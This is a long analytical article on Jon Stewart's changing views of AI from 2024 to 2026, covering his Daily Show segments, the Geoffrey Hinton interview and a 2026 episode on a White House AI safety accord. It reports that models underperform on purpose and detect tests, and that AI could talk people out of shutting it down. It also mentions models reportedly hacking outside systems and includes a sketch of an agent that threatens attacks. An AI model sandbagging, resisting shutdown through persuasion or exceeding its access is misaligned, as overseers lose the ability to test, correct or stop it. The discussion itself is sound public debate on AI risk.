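# Jon Stewart on artificial intelligence: from industry hype to extinction risk, 2024 to 2026

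## The April 2024 Daily Show segment on AI's promises

Jon Stewart is an American comedian who made his name with *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme on the cable channel Comedy Central. He hosted it from 1999 to 2015 and returned in February 2024, on Mondays only, as Poynter (2024) noted. Kennedy (2024) reported that he would also be an executive producer. In April 2024 he mocked AI companies' promises on the show and warned about jobs. In October 2025 he questioned the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at length about AI taking over, and in October 2026 he devoted an episode to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. This sequence suggests a sceptic who came to fear AI, though whether he did depends largely on what he said in April 2024.

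A comedy monologue is decent evidence of what Stewart finds absurd, but weaker evidence of what he thinks is likely. On *The Daily Show*, producers cut together clips of public figures and Stewart reacts to them; the people in the clips cannot reply. *Jon Stewart Discusses AI Dangers, Interviews Lina Khan, Who Apple Blocked* (Rowles, 2024) describes the Monday episodes as covering one big issue this way, followed by a longer interview with someone who knows the subject. Stewart's Thursday podcast, Comedy Central's *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*, has no monologue and advertises "in-depth conversations". Guests there can push back, and Stewart can ask follow-up questions. His interview with Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is of this kind, and The Singju Post has transcribed it.

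*AI hype* means claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence, usually made by those who sell it. *Misuse* is harm that people do with AI as a tool, for example by manipulating an election or making a weapon. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, which either misuse or loss of control could cause. Mass job loss, Stewart's main worry in 2024, is neither misuse nor loss of control, because a company that replaces its staff with software is using the product as sold, and the software is doing what its owner wants.

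### The dispute with Apple

Between his two spells at *The Daily Show*, Stewart made *The Problem with Jon Stewart* for Apple TV+. It ended in October 2023 after two seasons. According to Cracked's *Jon Stewart Finally Tackles A.I*, weeks before shooting was due to start on a third season, he told his staff that he had clashed with Apple over wanting to cover China and the threat of AI to human workers. Salon's *Why are they so afraid?* (2024) names the same two subjects, citing the New York Times, and attributes the split to "creative differences".

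Stewart gave his own version on air on 1 April 2024, to his guest Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. He said he had wanted her on his podcast while he worked for Apple, but the company had "literally said, 'Please don't talk to her.'" He added that Apple "wouldn't let us do even that dumb thing we just did", meaning the AI segment earlier in the show.

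Apple did not answer a request for comment, according to Morris (2024), *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*, so its motive can only be guessed. iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip Jon Stewart says Apple wouldn't let him* speculated that Apple, which was about to announce its own AI plans, did not want to show the technology in a bad light. According to that headline, Apple blocked this particular clip, but Stewart said only that Apple would not let him do even something like it, which does not necessarily mean that anyone at Apple had seen a script.

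### Cures, toast and the "people tax"

Stewart opens the segment with two examples of misuse: a doctored picture, shared by Donald Trump, of President Joe Biden hog-tied in a pickup, and fake phone calls in Biden's voice telling Democrats not to vote. He says better AI will make it harder to separate fact from fiction, "which can be terrifying". Then he turns, sarcastically, to the good news that the people in charge of AI expect it to make everything better, and the rest of the segment is about them.

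TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’* gives the fullest account of the promises and Stewart's response to them. One executive, whom The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story* identifies as Google's Sundar Pichai, ranks AI above fire and electricity, and Stewart celebrates by swearing at fire. Others promise an answer to climate change and tools for scientists to "cure, prevent and manage all diseases". Stewart grants all this for the sake of argument and asks what people are using AI for now. The segment then cuts to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demonstrating AI that helps to make toast. Stewart objects that humans already know how to make toast, and he suggests that the companies work on the diseases and the climate while "we'll hold down the fort".

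It is a good joke but a weak refutation. iMore attributes the promise about diseases to Zuckerberg and quotes its deadline as the end of "this century", so a silly product in 2024 is little evidence either way. The toast does show that the sellers were promising far more than they chose to demonstrate, which is hype in the sense above.

Stewart then turns to jobs. He plays a clip of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying that AI is about "empowering the human" and not about removing people. Stewart replies that the executives "do let the real truth slip out every now and again", as quoted in Upworthy's *Jon Stewart explains why AI will never benefit the common man*, and he plays more clips as examples. In one, a speaker looks forward to productivity "without the tax of more people", and Stewart explains that the "people tax" was "formerly referred to as employees". In another,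 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says, "These are fundamentally labor-replacing tools." An unsigned recap, Arts University Bournemouth's *Jon Stewart Unleashes His Censored AI Critiques*, describes another chief executive who had replaced 90 percent of his staff with AI and conceded that this is "brutal" if you think "as a human".

One job suggested for workers replaced by AI is "prompt engineer", a person who writes instructions for an AI system. Stewart renames it "types question guy" and argues that AI could easily take over that job too. He was a little early, since the job could still command a six-figure salary that July, according to NPR's *One of the hottest jobs in AI right now* (2024). The episode, whose full title includes Stewart's nickname, also discussed how long the demand could last.

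In the last part, on government, Stewart shows lawmakers who plainly know little about AI, then presidents from George H. W. Bush in the early 1990s to Joe Biden promising that workers displaced by technology can retrain. "But that's the game," he concludes. He says that whether the cause is globalization, industrialization or AI, people's accustomed way of life cannot compete with "the promise of more profits and new markets", and adds that this sounds brutal "if you're a human".

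### The argument under the jokes

Without the jokes, Stewart's case comes to something like this:

1. Earlier technologies arrived with the promise of a life without drudgery.
2. Profit, and not the promise, decided how companies used them.
3. Workers paid for it with their jobs, and retraining did not make up the loss.
4. Lawmakers understand AI too poorly to do any better this time.

So AI will turn out like the others. The first and third premises are about history, the second is about incentives, and the fourth is about the competence of government. The argument also needs a fifth premise about AI's abilities, namely that AI can do enough of people's work for employers to prefer it. Stewart never states this premise outright but lets the executives supply it.

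Stewart's argument is weakest where he disbelieves these people about cures but believes them about layoffs. Calling AI "labor-replacing" is also advertising when the listener is an investor or a company with a large payroll, so it doesn't deserve more credit just because it sounds like a confession. Stewart himself remarked two months later that executives say this sort of thing to shareholders. The clips are strong evidence for the premise about incentives, since they show that some executives would like to employ fewer people and see little to be ashamed of in it. But as evidence that AI can do the work, they are about as weak as the promise to cure all diseases.

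The segment's historical premises are also uneven. Its montage of six presidents shows that both parties made the same promise about retraining for some thirty years, but not that retraining failed. Technology did eliminate particular trades, yet far more Americans had jobs at the end of those thirty years than at the start. That is no comfort to someone whose own trade disappeared, which is Stewart's point, but "they come for our jobs" describes some trades more accurately than it describes employment overall.

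The A.V. Club's critic wrote that the technology "doesn't do anything better than a human" and also that executives mean to replace whole sections of the workforce with it. These claims are compatible up to a point, because an employer can use a machine that does the job worse if it works so cheaply that customers put up with the result. A company can already replace its support desk with a bad chatbot, for example. AI's trouble with the toaster makes it harder to believe that it will replace office workers, but a kitchen demonstration is a poor guide to how the same kind of software handles invoices.

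But the worse AI is, the fewer workers employers can profitably replace with it. Weak AI threatens workers in some trades. It would have to be good at most jobs to threaten most of them, and then the promises Stewart laughs at in the first half of the segment would start to look less silly. On 1 April he could both mock those promises and complain about job losses, because he was talking about people losing work "not in the future, but now", which even mediocre AI can cause.

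### Lina Khan on monopoly

The interview that followed is mostly about antitrust law, and AI comes up late. Khan explained the FTC's case against Amazon, which she accused of filling its search results with junk ads and raising fees until some small sellers pay it one dollar out of every two. In its case against Facebook, the FTC alleges that the company bought Instagram and WhatsApp because it could not compete with them on mobile phones. Khan said her agency has about 1,200 employees and that the companies' lawyers sometimes outnumber its own by ten to one. These details partly support Stewart's fourth premise, though they point more to a shortage of staff than to a lack of understanding.

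Khan said that the FTC was investigating whether investments and partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers gave the large companies undue influence. She was also worried about price-fixing by algorithm. As The Ticker's *FTC's Lina Khan talks Big Tech monopolies on The Daily Show* summarises it, competing hotels that all leave their prices to the same software may in effect be fixing prices without ever meeting. Stewart complained that Apple, Microsoft and Google were buying up AI start-ups in an "arms race" that would end in a monopoly or an oligopoly. He asked what she would propose to control AI, explaining that his concern was not censorship but "these few companies controlling the entire mechanism". Khan answered that "there's no AI exemption from the laws on the books". She said regulators had let themselves be dazzled once before, when they took a hands-off approach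 to social media.

Near the end, Stewart asks the one question that could be about something larger, whether government will catch up "before something truly catastrophic happens through AI". He does not say what the catastrophe would be. In the transcript, Comedy Central's *Lina Khan Explains the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the question comes straight after a complaint about companies that collect large amounts of data and build algorithms harmful to children and to political discourse, so he probably meant a worse version of what social media had already done. Khan's answer fits that reading. She said "there's no inevitable outcome" and that the public should use its policy tools so that Americans get the benefits and not all of the harms.

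Neither of them mentions extinction or AI that escapes human control, and neither do the recaps of the monologue in TheWrap, iMore and The A.V. Club. The recaps could have missed a passing joke, but they are unlikely to have missed a theme. Comedy Central's own summary, *Jon Stewart On The False Promises of AI*, describes the subject as technology "to make human workers obsolete".

### "Our own destruction"

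In June 2024, on Matthew Belloni's entertainment-business podcast *The Town*, Stewart said: "We are aiding and abetting in our own destruction; it makes no sense." He was talking about the destruction of livelihoods, though the line sounds like a change of subject when quoted alone. He meant that workers supply the material for their own replacement, because companies train AI on their work so that it can do the same work more efficiently. He said AI would "decimate labor" as the Industrial Revolution had, but much faster, and he warned the film industry's development executives that it was coming for them too. *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI* (Berger, 2024) put the first half of the quotation in its headline and opened with Berger's own phrase, a "potential human-aided robot takeover".

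By June, Stewart's estimate of the technology had changed, and he was no longer treating it as a kitchen gadget like the toaster. He now supposed that the public was seeing only a basic version, and that the companies' confidential ones were probably "frighteningly capable of replacing 70% of the labor force". Berger reports no evidence from Stewart for the figure, and it is hard to think what evidence he could have had about products he had not seen. He had nothing to sell, but his claim, like the executives', went beyond what he could know.

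His view of politics had not changed. He complained that elderly politicians were asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to help them with the problem, much as they had once welcomed the social media companies whose executives they now scold at hearings. He did not think the upheaval was inevitable, though he said it would take "quite a bit to get it back in the bag". He told Belloni that the real question was how to use AI as a tool "without it becoming the factory", an image that still assumes AI has owners and does what they want.

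## The October 2025 interview with Geoffrey Hinton

Stewart returned to the subject of AI in October 2025, interviewing two guests in three days. He still thought of AI as a tool with an owner. Tristan Harris, on *The Daily Show*, gave him more reasons to distrust the owners. Geoffrey Hinton, on *The Weekly Show*, agreed about the owners but told him that AI might not remain a tool.

### Tristan Harris on jobs and the race between companies

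Harris worked on ethics at Google and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology. He was Stewart's guest on 6 October, in an episode mostly about the government shutdown. According to TheTVDB's *Tristan Harris* (2025), the two discussed a 13 percent drop in entry-level work due to existing AI, companies that put being first to market ahead of safety, and how relying on AI stifles people's growth.

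The 13 percent figure is better evidence for Stewart's 2024 complaint about jobs than the executives' boasts he played then, because it describes something that has already happened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll data (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reports a matching figure, but only for workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, not for entry-level work as a whole.

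The race between companies makes all this harder to fix, since a company that stops to test its product may lose the market to one that doesn't. Harris discussed the race again that December in GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025). By February, according to Fortune (2026), he was saying that AI would do all of the economy's cognitive labour "for less than minimum wage" and that people could lose political power along with their jobs. He also said that changing course might take "a massive political backlash". Stewart could accept nearly all of this without changing his views, because none of it requires AI to disobey anyone.

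### From search engine to neural network

Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who has worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, since the 1970s. He quit Google in 2023 over worries about what AI could lead to, PBS News Hour reported in *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society*. Stewart recorded the interview with him on 8 October 2025 and released it the next day as "AI: What Could Go Wrong?" Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* reproduces the show's own captions for the 98-minute conversation.

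Stewart opens by admitting that he isn't sure what AI is. In his experience it is "just a slightly more flattering search engine" that compliments him on his question before answering it. He had already promised his listeners an "it will kill us all part", so he knew Hinton would talk about extinction, but he spends about half the interview learning how AI works.

Hinton starts by explaining how the brain works. All a neuron can do is "sometimes go ping". Pings from other neurons count as votes for or against its own ping, and the brain learns by changing the strength of the connections, meaning how many votes each neuron gets. A concept such as "spoon" is a coalition of neurons that ping together. Most of them also ping for "fork". Stewart is delighted that "your brain operates on peer pressure".

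Then Hinton designs a network that can tell whether a picture contains a bird. In the bottom layer, a million neurons register the brightness of the pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 image. A neuron in the next layer has strong positive connections to a column of three pixels and strong negative connections to the column on its right. If the two columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel out. If the left one is bright and the right one dark, the neuron activates, indicating a bit of edge. Higher up, some neurons respond to edges that meet in a "pointy thing", which might be a beak, and others to a rough circle, which might be an eye. A beak and an eye in the right positions suggest a head. If there is also a chicken's foot and the end of a wing, the picture probably contains a bird.

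Setting all these connections by hand would take far too long. Another method is to start with random connections, so that the network outputs "50% bird" for every picture, then strengthen one connection slightly and see whether the results improve. That would work in principle, but there are a trillion connections and each needs many adjustments. Backpropagation is faster because it calculates for every connection at once whether to make it stronger or weaker. Hinton and his colleagues had it in 1986 and "were very disappointed when it didn't work". They had too little data and computing power, by a factor of a billion in Hinton's first estimate, though he then lowers that to a million. Smaller transistors eventually provided the computing power, and the web provided the data. Given enough pictures and the right answers, the network develops edge detectors and beak detectors that nobody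 designed.

Language models learn in the same way. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns probabilities to possible next words, and backpropagation adjusts the connections to make the actual next word more probable. Stewart concludes, as many people do, that the model doesn't understand anything and that this is "merely a statistical exercise". Hinton responds by asking how Stewart chooses his own next word. Stewart doesn't know, and Hinton tells him that people do it in much the same way as the models.

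This reply is good but too quick. Stewart may not know how he talks, but he could still be doing it differently from a language model, and Hinton soon grants that the models are "not exactly like us". The contrast with ordinary software matters more to the question of danger. A programmer can find the faulty rule in an ordinary program and rewrite it, but nobody wrote the rules in a neural network, so there is no such line to correct when it does something unwelcome.

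Stewart then asks whether enough data and processing power would make these systems work just like human brains, whether even a moral code is only pings (Hinton thinks so), and when Hinton first stepped back and thought "wait a second". "I did it too late," Hinton says. Until early 2023 he had assumed there would be plenty of time to worry about a takeover. Then he realised that digital networks have an advantage over brains. A thousand copies of one network can each read a different part of the internet and then average the changes to their connections, so every copy learns what all of them have read.

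Ott (2025) doubted that he had ever heard a clearer explanation of neural networks, in *What Could Go Wrong?*, a blog post from the day after the release. He concluded that AI companies may well be in a bubble but that the technology is not a hoax and won't disappear, a conclusion viewers would not have drawn from Stewart's toast routine in 2024.

### Misuse first

Hinton's explanation of how models are trained initially strengthened the view Stewart already had. Hinton said that after a model has learned to predict words, people rate its output as good or bad, much like training a dog. Stewart immediately thought of Elon Musk, who had found his chatbot Grok too "woke" and had it changed, and asked how much the operators still control. Hinton answered that they control what they reinforce. "So it is still at the whim of its operator," Stewart replied.

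Hinton only half agrees, saying that the shaping is "fairly superficial" and that somebody else can later take the same model and shape it differently. A criminal can therefore undo a company's precautions. This should also trouble anyone who hopes that such training will keep a much more capable system obedient, but Stewart doesn't pick up on that. He concludes that the greatest threat is the people who have developed AI and can weaponize it, "not necessarily it becomes sentient and takes over the world". His example is the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when the New York Times writer Ross Douthat suggested that he would prefer the human race to endure. Stewart called the pause "more frightening to me than AI itself".

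Hinton then separates the risks and calls misuse by bad actors "more urgent". His first example is the US midterm elections. Anyone who wanted to corrupt them would need detailed data on American citizens, he says, and he drily asks whether Stewart can think of somebody who has been collecting it. He also cites Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used voters' Facebook data for targeted advertising around the Brexit referendum, but concedes that nobody properly investigated whether it decided the result. He therefore offers little evidence that such manipulation swings elections, and his argument is mostly about what better tools could do.

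Stewart compares older propaganda to a chef adding a little butter and sugar, and says AI may produce the equivalent of ultra-processed food, engineered in a laboratory to get past people's brains. Hinton likes the analogy. Stewart then asks whether new nerve agents are another risk, and Hinton says they are.

Stewart seems to agree with Hinton when he says that misuse is the risk "most in my mind", although Hinton has ranked the dangers by how soon they will arrive, and a later danger can still be worse.

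### "Much smarter than people"

Hinton begins his case for the later danger by saying that most experts now expect AI to be much smarter than people within 20 years. He doesn't cite a survey. His argument depends only on the possibility that such AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, not on the exact date.

Stewart first responds that this might be good. "Nobody damages people like people," he says, and a smarter version of us might see that it could build an atom bomb and decide not to. Hinton accepts that possibility and says that "nobody has any idea what's going to happen" and that people, himself included, are going by gut feeling. He sounded more pessimistic two months later, when he told GZERO Media (2025) that if AI systems do get smarter than us, there is "a significant chance they'll take over". The two statements are compatible, because someone who is very unsure whether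 a catastrophe will happen should usually give it a significant chance.

Stewart asks whether people press on with AI because "the possibility is too good or the money is too good", and Hinton says that for many it is the money and the power. Stewart suggests that the heads of the big technology companies all want to be the next emperor and are fighting it out like gods on Mount Olympus. Hinton sees "quite a lot of truth" in this. But when Stewart complains about 80-year-old senators who understand nothing, Hinton defends them, saying he had recently talked to Bernie Sanders, who was "getting the idea".

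Hinton was more impressed by China. He had met a Politburo member, an engineer who did postdoctoral work in London, and thought the man understood the danger of AI taking over. Hinton argues that governments will cooperate on preventing a takeover because none of them wants one anywhere. A country that learned how to build a very smart AI with no wish to take over would gladly tell the rest. He expects China and Europe to lead this cooperation, because the United States "just want to dominate". He doesn't expect governments to help one another resist election interference, because they all interfere in one another's elections, and he doesn't expect them to share methods for making AI smarter.

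The first of Stewart's two objections is that it would be hard to verify an AI's intentions, because an intelligent enough AI could simply assure its makers that it had no such plans ("sure, no, I'm cool"). Hinton replies, "They already do that." He says that models under test pretend to be dumber than they are, and that one recently asked its testers to be honest and tell it whether this was a test. These are two different behaviours, because a model can notice a test without underperforming on it. Researchers have seen both, but often in experiments that gave the model a reason to underperform, so Hinton's "already" is true of some models in some conditions. That still supports Stewart's objection, because passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can behave differently when it recognises the test.

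Stewart's other objection is that every country will want AI for competitive advantage, as with nuclear weapons, where the countries that have them cooperate mainly to stop others from getting them. Hinton says this will be true of AI capabilities, but not of preventing an AI takeover. He is probably right that governments would share a safety method if it didn't put them at a disadvantage. But if using the method made AI slower or more expensive to develop, each government would be tempted to leave it to the others. Climate policy has been difficult even though countries share an interest in avoiding disaster. One conversation with one Politburo member is also weak evidence of what China would do.

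### The off switch

Late in the interview, Stewart lists the dangers discussed so far. He says the one he is "really worried about" is "weaponized bad actors", and that "sentient AI that's going to turn on humans" is "harder for me to wrap my head around".

Hinton asks why AI would have to be sentient. Stewart replies that he imagines sentience comes with ego, and ego with a belief that one knows better. He pictures AI on a bar stool in his hometown, grumbling that "these idiots don't know what they're doing". Hinton suspects that most people don't know what they mean by "sentient", and he digresses at length about the mind.

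Hinton argues that chatbots that can see already have subjective experiences. If he took LSD and reported a subjective experience of little pink elephants, he says, he would only mean that his perception had gone wrong, and he would be describing what would have to be in front of him for it to be right. He rejects most people's view that the elephants exist in a kind of inner theatre. He then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that tries to point at an object but points to one side, because someone has secretly put a prism over the lens. On learning of the trick, the chatbot says that the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of seeing it elsewhere. Hinton argues that it would be using the words just as people do.

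The argument depends on his definition. Anyone who thinks that an experience also feels like something will answer that the prism example shows a machine correcting an error, not that it feels anything. The chatbot's own testimony can't settle the question, since Hinton himself says that models have false beliefs about themselves, learned from people's writing.

More importantly for Stewart, the digression doesn't explain why AI would want to take over, which is the step he was missing. Hinton has explained why AI could become smarter than people and why tests may not expose its intentions. The usual answer in AI safety research doesn't assume that AI has an ego. A system with almost any goal will do better at it with more resources and control, and it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Hinton doesn't make this argument to Stewart, who is left with the AI on the bar stool,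 a character from fiction. Stewart found the idea hard to grasp, but that is little evidence of how he would have judged the full argument.

Hinton tells Stewart that digital minds are immortal, because anyone who has kept a record of the connection strengths can destroy the hardware, build new hardware later and bring back the same being. Stewart asks why we should be so afraid of something when "we just have to unplug it". Hinton answers that an AI much smarter than people would be much better than any person at persuasion, so it could talk whoever is in charge of the plug out of pulling it. He adds that it wouldn't need a body to get other things done, just as someone who wanted to invade the US capital wouldn't have to go there in person, but would "just have to be good at persuasion".

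This is Hinton's strongest argument in the interview, because Stewart has already accepted its premise. When they discussed triggered voters and ultra-processed speech earlier, they both assumed that AI can influence people's minds. Hinton only has to drop the assumption that a human is directing it. His reply doesn't rule out precautions, such as requiring several people to agree before anyone can cancel a shutdown, but every precaution would have to withstand persuasion by the same AI.

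Stewart is impressed. He says it all sounds like a freshman-year conversation in a college basement and reminds him of Isaac Asimov and Stanley Kubrick, but these things are "now all within the realm of the possible". Hinton says that people never had the technology for them before and now do.

### "After Skynet"

Near the end of the interview, Stewart asks about two other dangers, AI's use of electricity and the economic distress that would follow if a financial bubble collapsed. He calls these "much more parochial concerns" and asks how they rank. Hinton considers them genuine threats, but "they're not going to destroy humanity", whereas AI taking over might. He also considers them less serious than the release of a virus that is very lethal, very contagious and slow. Releasing such a virus would be misuse of AI, which is Stewart's main worry, so Hinton's ranking implies that misuse can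 be about as bad as a takeover.

Stewart had moved some way since April 2024, when loss of control didn't come up. He now gave it a serious hearing, raised sensible objections and granted that it could happen, but he did not adopt Hinton's view of how much it matters. In his closing list he still called it "its own intelligence creating extinction or whatever that is", which suggests he wasn't deeply worried about it. He did say that misuse worried him more, but that was before the exchange about unplugging, and he never repeated the comparison afterwards, so Hinton may have shifted him a little further than his words show.

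After Hinton leaves, Stewart talks to his producers, Gillian Spear and Brittany Mehmedovic. The Singju Post mixes up the speakers here and gives many of the producers' lines to Hinton. It also has Stewart saying that it will be up to the technology companies "to both explain and choose how to regulate" AI, which would make him sound resigned to letting AI companies set and police their own safety rules. The captions in Ludditus assign the remark to Spear. In them, Stewart adds "And profit off of it", which is much more like him, and he criticized self-regulation again a year later, in the episode that The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* reviewed.

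Spear then wonders when everyone will realise that countries have to coordinate against an existential threat. If people behave as they always have, Stewart says, "it will be after Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compares it to global warming, which he expects people to take seriously once the water is about halfway up his nose. His prediction is about politicians, and he could make it even if he thought a takeover quite unlikely. But he began the interview by describing AI as a flattering search engine and ended it by comparing AI to a danger he plainly believes is real.

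## The October 2026 Daily Show episode on superintelligence

Early in 2026 Stewart called AI an "existential threat". AI researchers use that phrase for dangers to humanity's survival, but Stewart went on to describe data centres, the water and electricity they use, and the money behind them. Like "our own destruction" two years earlier, the phrase sounds more like Hinton's warnings than Stewart's actual complaint does.

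His podcast that spring also focused on work and money. On 22 April he discussed AI and the future of work with the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor (MIT, 2026). He also interviewed the journalist Josh Tyrangiel about useful AI, a subject his 2024 monologue had reduced to a joke about toast. In June the historian Quinn Slobodian discussed his book *Muskism* on the show. The Singju Post's introduction to the transcript (2026) describes men like Elon Musk as "techno-kings" who treat government infrastructure as a playground for experiments. In September, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession*, Stewart offered a theory about Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI that involved the computer-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

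On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Three weeks later, the White House announced its response to the industry's safety problems. Stewart discussed both on The Daily Show on 5 October.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

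The accord's title overstates its scope, which is "frontier models", the most capable ones that companies are training or have already released, whether or not they surpass people at anything. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official American usage the term now includes an ordinary chatbot.

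According to Mascellino, each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and after release. They should address cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
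3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called this "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That description doesn't quite fit the third layer, which involves an outside auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company could ignore a bad report without breaking any rule. Trump said the accord was "morally binding" and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". According to the accord's text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

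Opinions differed on how much the accord achieved. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, told reporters that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", so he may have thought the accord left the main question open.

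### Promises and survival

As in 2024, Stewart began his monologue with the industry's promises. According to The A.V. Club's review of the episode, he played clips of the heads of Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies predicting an end to poverty, disease and drudgery. This time he alternated them with clips of the same people stammering about what would happen to jobs or to the human species.

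He then asked why Trump was leaving such people to regulate themselves. "What, did they give you millions of dollars or something?" he said, then told the audience he was hearing that they had. Musk did give $290 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, and Trump has traded shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, as Boyle reported in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump's Potentially World-Ending Grift* (2026). The White House told the BBC that there was no conflict of interest because neither Trump nor his family can influence how his portfolio is invested. Even without that denial, the money would show only that Trump had a motive. He had other reasons to leave the industry alone, including the "unbelievable growth" he expected from it and his wish to beat China.

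The companies' conflict of interest is a better argument because it doesn't depend on anyone taking a bribe. Stewart played a clip of Trump saying that "seriously high-IQ people" were "watching over each other". He replied sarcastically that such people would never have trouble making sure that nobody crosses "moral and legal lines", citing the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is apt because the banks had outside checkers too. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities while collecting fees from the firms that issued them. The independent auditor in the accord could have a similar conflict if the company chooses and pays it.

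Trump's remark has some merit, because rival companies have a reason to expose one another's failures and the expertise to spot them, which many regulators lack. But they also share an interest in keeping regulation light. Stewart's side got better evidence on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu describes that report alongside Anthropic's leaked prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it does show that Anthropic was asking people to invest in something it said might threaten everyone,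 which is close to the contradiction in Stewart's montage.

### "10 to 25 percent"

The A.V. Club's review cites a "purported 10 to 25 percent chance" that AI destroys humanity and links to a BBC story for the figure. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes the same story. The lower figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic. The day after Coxon resigned, newspapers around the world reported that Hubinger believes there is a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade.

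Hubinger considered the current risk low, and his 10 percent estimate was for a future without proper safeguards, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. The condition about safeguards matters for Stewart's argument. If the estimate assumes poor safeguards, it is partly an estimate of how well arrangements like the accord will work. Someone who trusted the accord could therefore accept Hubinger's reasoning and still expect a lower risk.

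The full range matches an estimate Amodei gave in 2023 on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, where he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate included misuse and conflict between nations, as well as models going wrong by themselves, and many people could survive a catastrophe of that size. So "10 to 25 percent" is a reasonable summary of how worried some people at Anthropic are, but it isn't an estimate of extinction risk that the field has agreed on.

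Researchers call a number like this their "p(doom)", which is the subject of *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Nobody can calculate it from past cases, since there haven't been any, and equally well-informed people give very different answers. Stewart's argument only requires the chance to be more than negligible, because no government would license a power station with even a one percent chance of killing everyone, or leave the inspections to its owner. He relied on the executives and their staff for that claim about the chance, much as he had relied on executives about layoffs in 2024. They are somewhat better witnesses this time, because warning that a product may kill its customers would normally hurt sales, although it also advertises how powerful the product is.

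### Slowing down and the China reply

Stewart's own proposal, posed as a question, was to "just fucking slow this down" instead of letting people with a clear conflict of interest do the regulating.

Part of the answer is the race that Tristan Harris had described on the show a year earlier. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but his company, Anthropic, would lose ground if it slowed down alone. A rule that bound every company would solve this problem within the United States. The accord doesn't solve it, because it is voluntary and none of its four layers limits how fast companies develop AI.

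Republican politicians gave the other part of the answer in the clips Stewart played next, which were mostly about China. Senator Ted Cruz said he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Stewart offered a third option, "No killer robots. Maybe?", and apologised in case someone had already suggested it. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has been suggesting it since 2013.

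The two recaps quote Cruz slightly differently. In Boyle's, he predicts flatly that there "are going to be killer robots", while The A.V. Club quotes him as saying "If there are going to be killer robots". Stewart's reply works best against the first version, in which Cruz assumes what Stewart wants to question. It is more of a change of subject after the second, in which Cruz only says which robots he would prefer if they are built anyway.

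Cruz has a point about weapons that obey orders. If China builds them and the United States doesn't, Americans are worse off, and Stewart's third option requires Chinese agreement. But if humans lose control of a machine and nobody can stop it, Americans don't benefit from having built it first. That is why Hinton hoped governments would cooperate to prevent a takeover. Stewart didn't make this argument in either recap, and the phrase "killer robots" makes the two dangers easy to confuse because it covers both a drone that follows orders and the Terminator.

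### The mascot

The monologue then turned into a sketch about Jolly, the cuddly animated mascot of Meta's AI agent, Muse. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. In a squeaky voice that sounded a lot like Stewart's, Jolly danced, dismissed his objections and asked for his power of attorney, supposedly to make life easier. It also knew an embarrassing story from his youth. When Stewart remained unimpressed, it stopped being friendly and threatened to "infiltrate your water systems and launch missiles".

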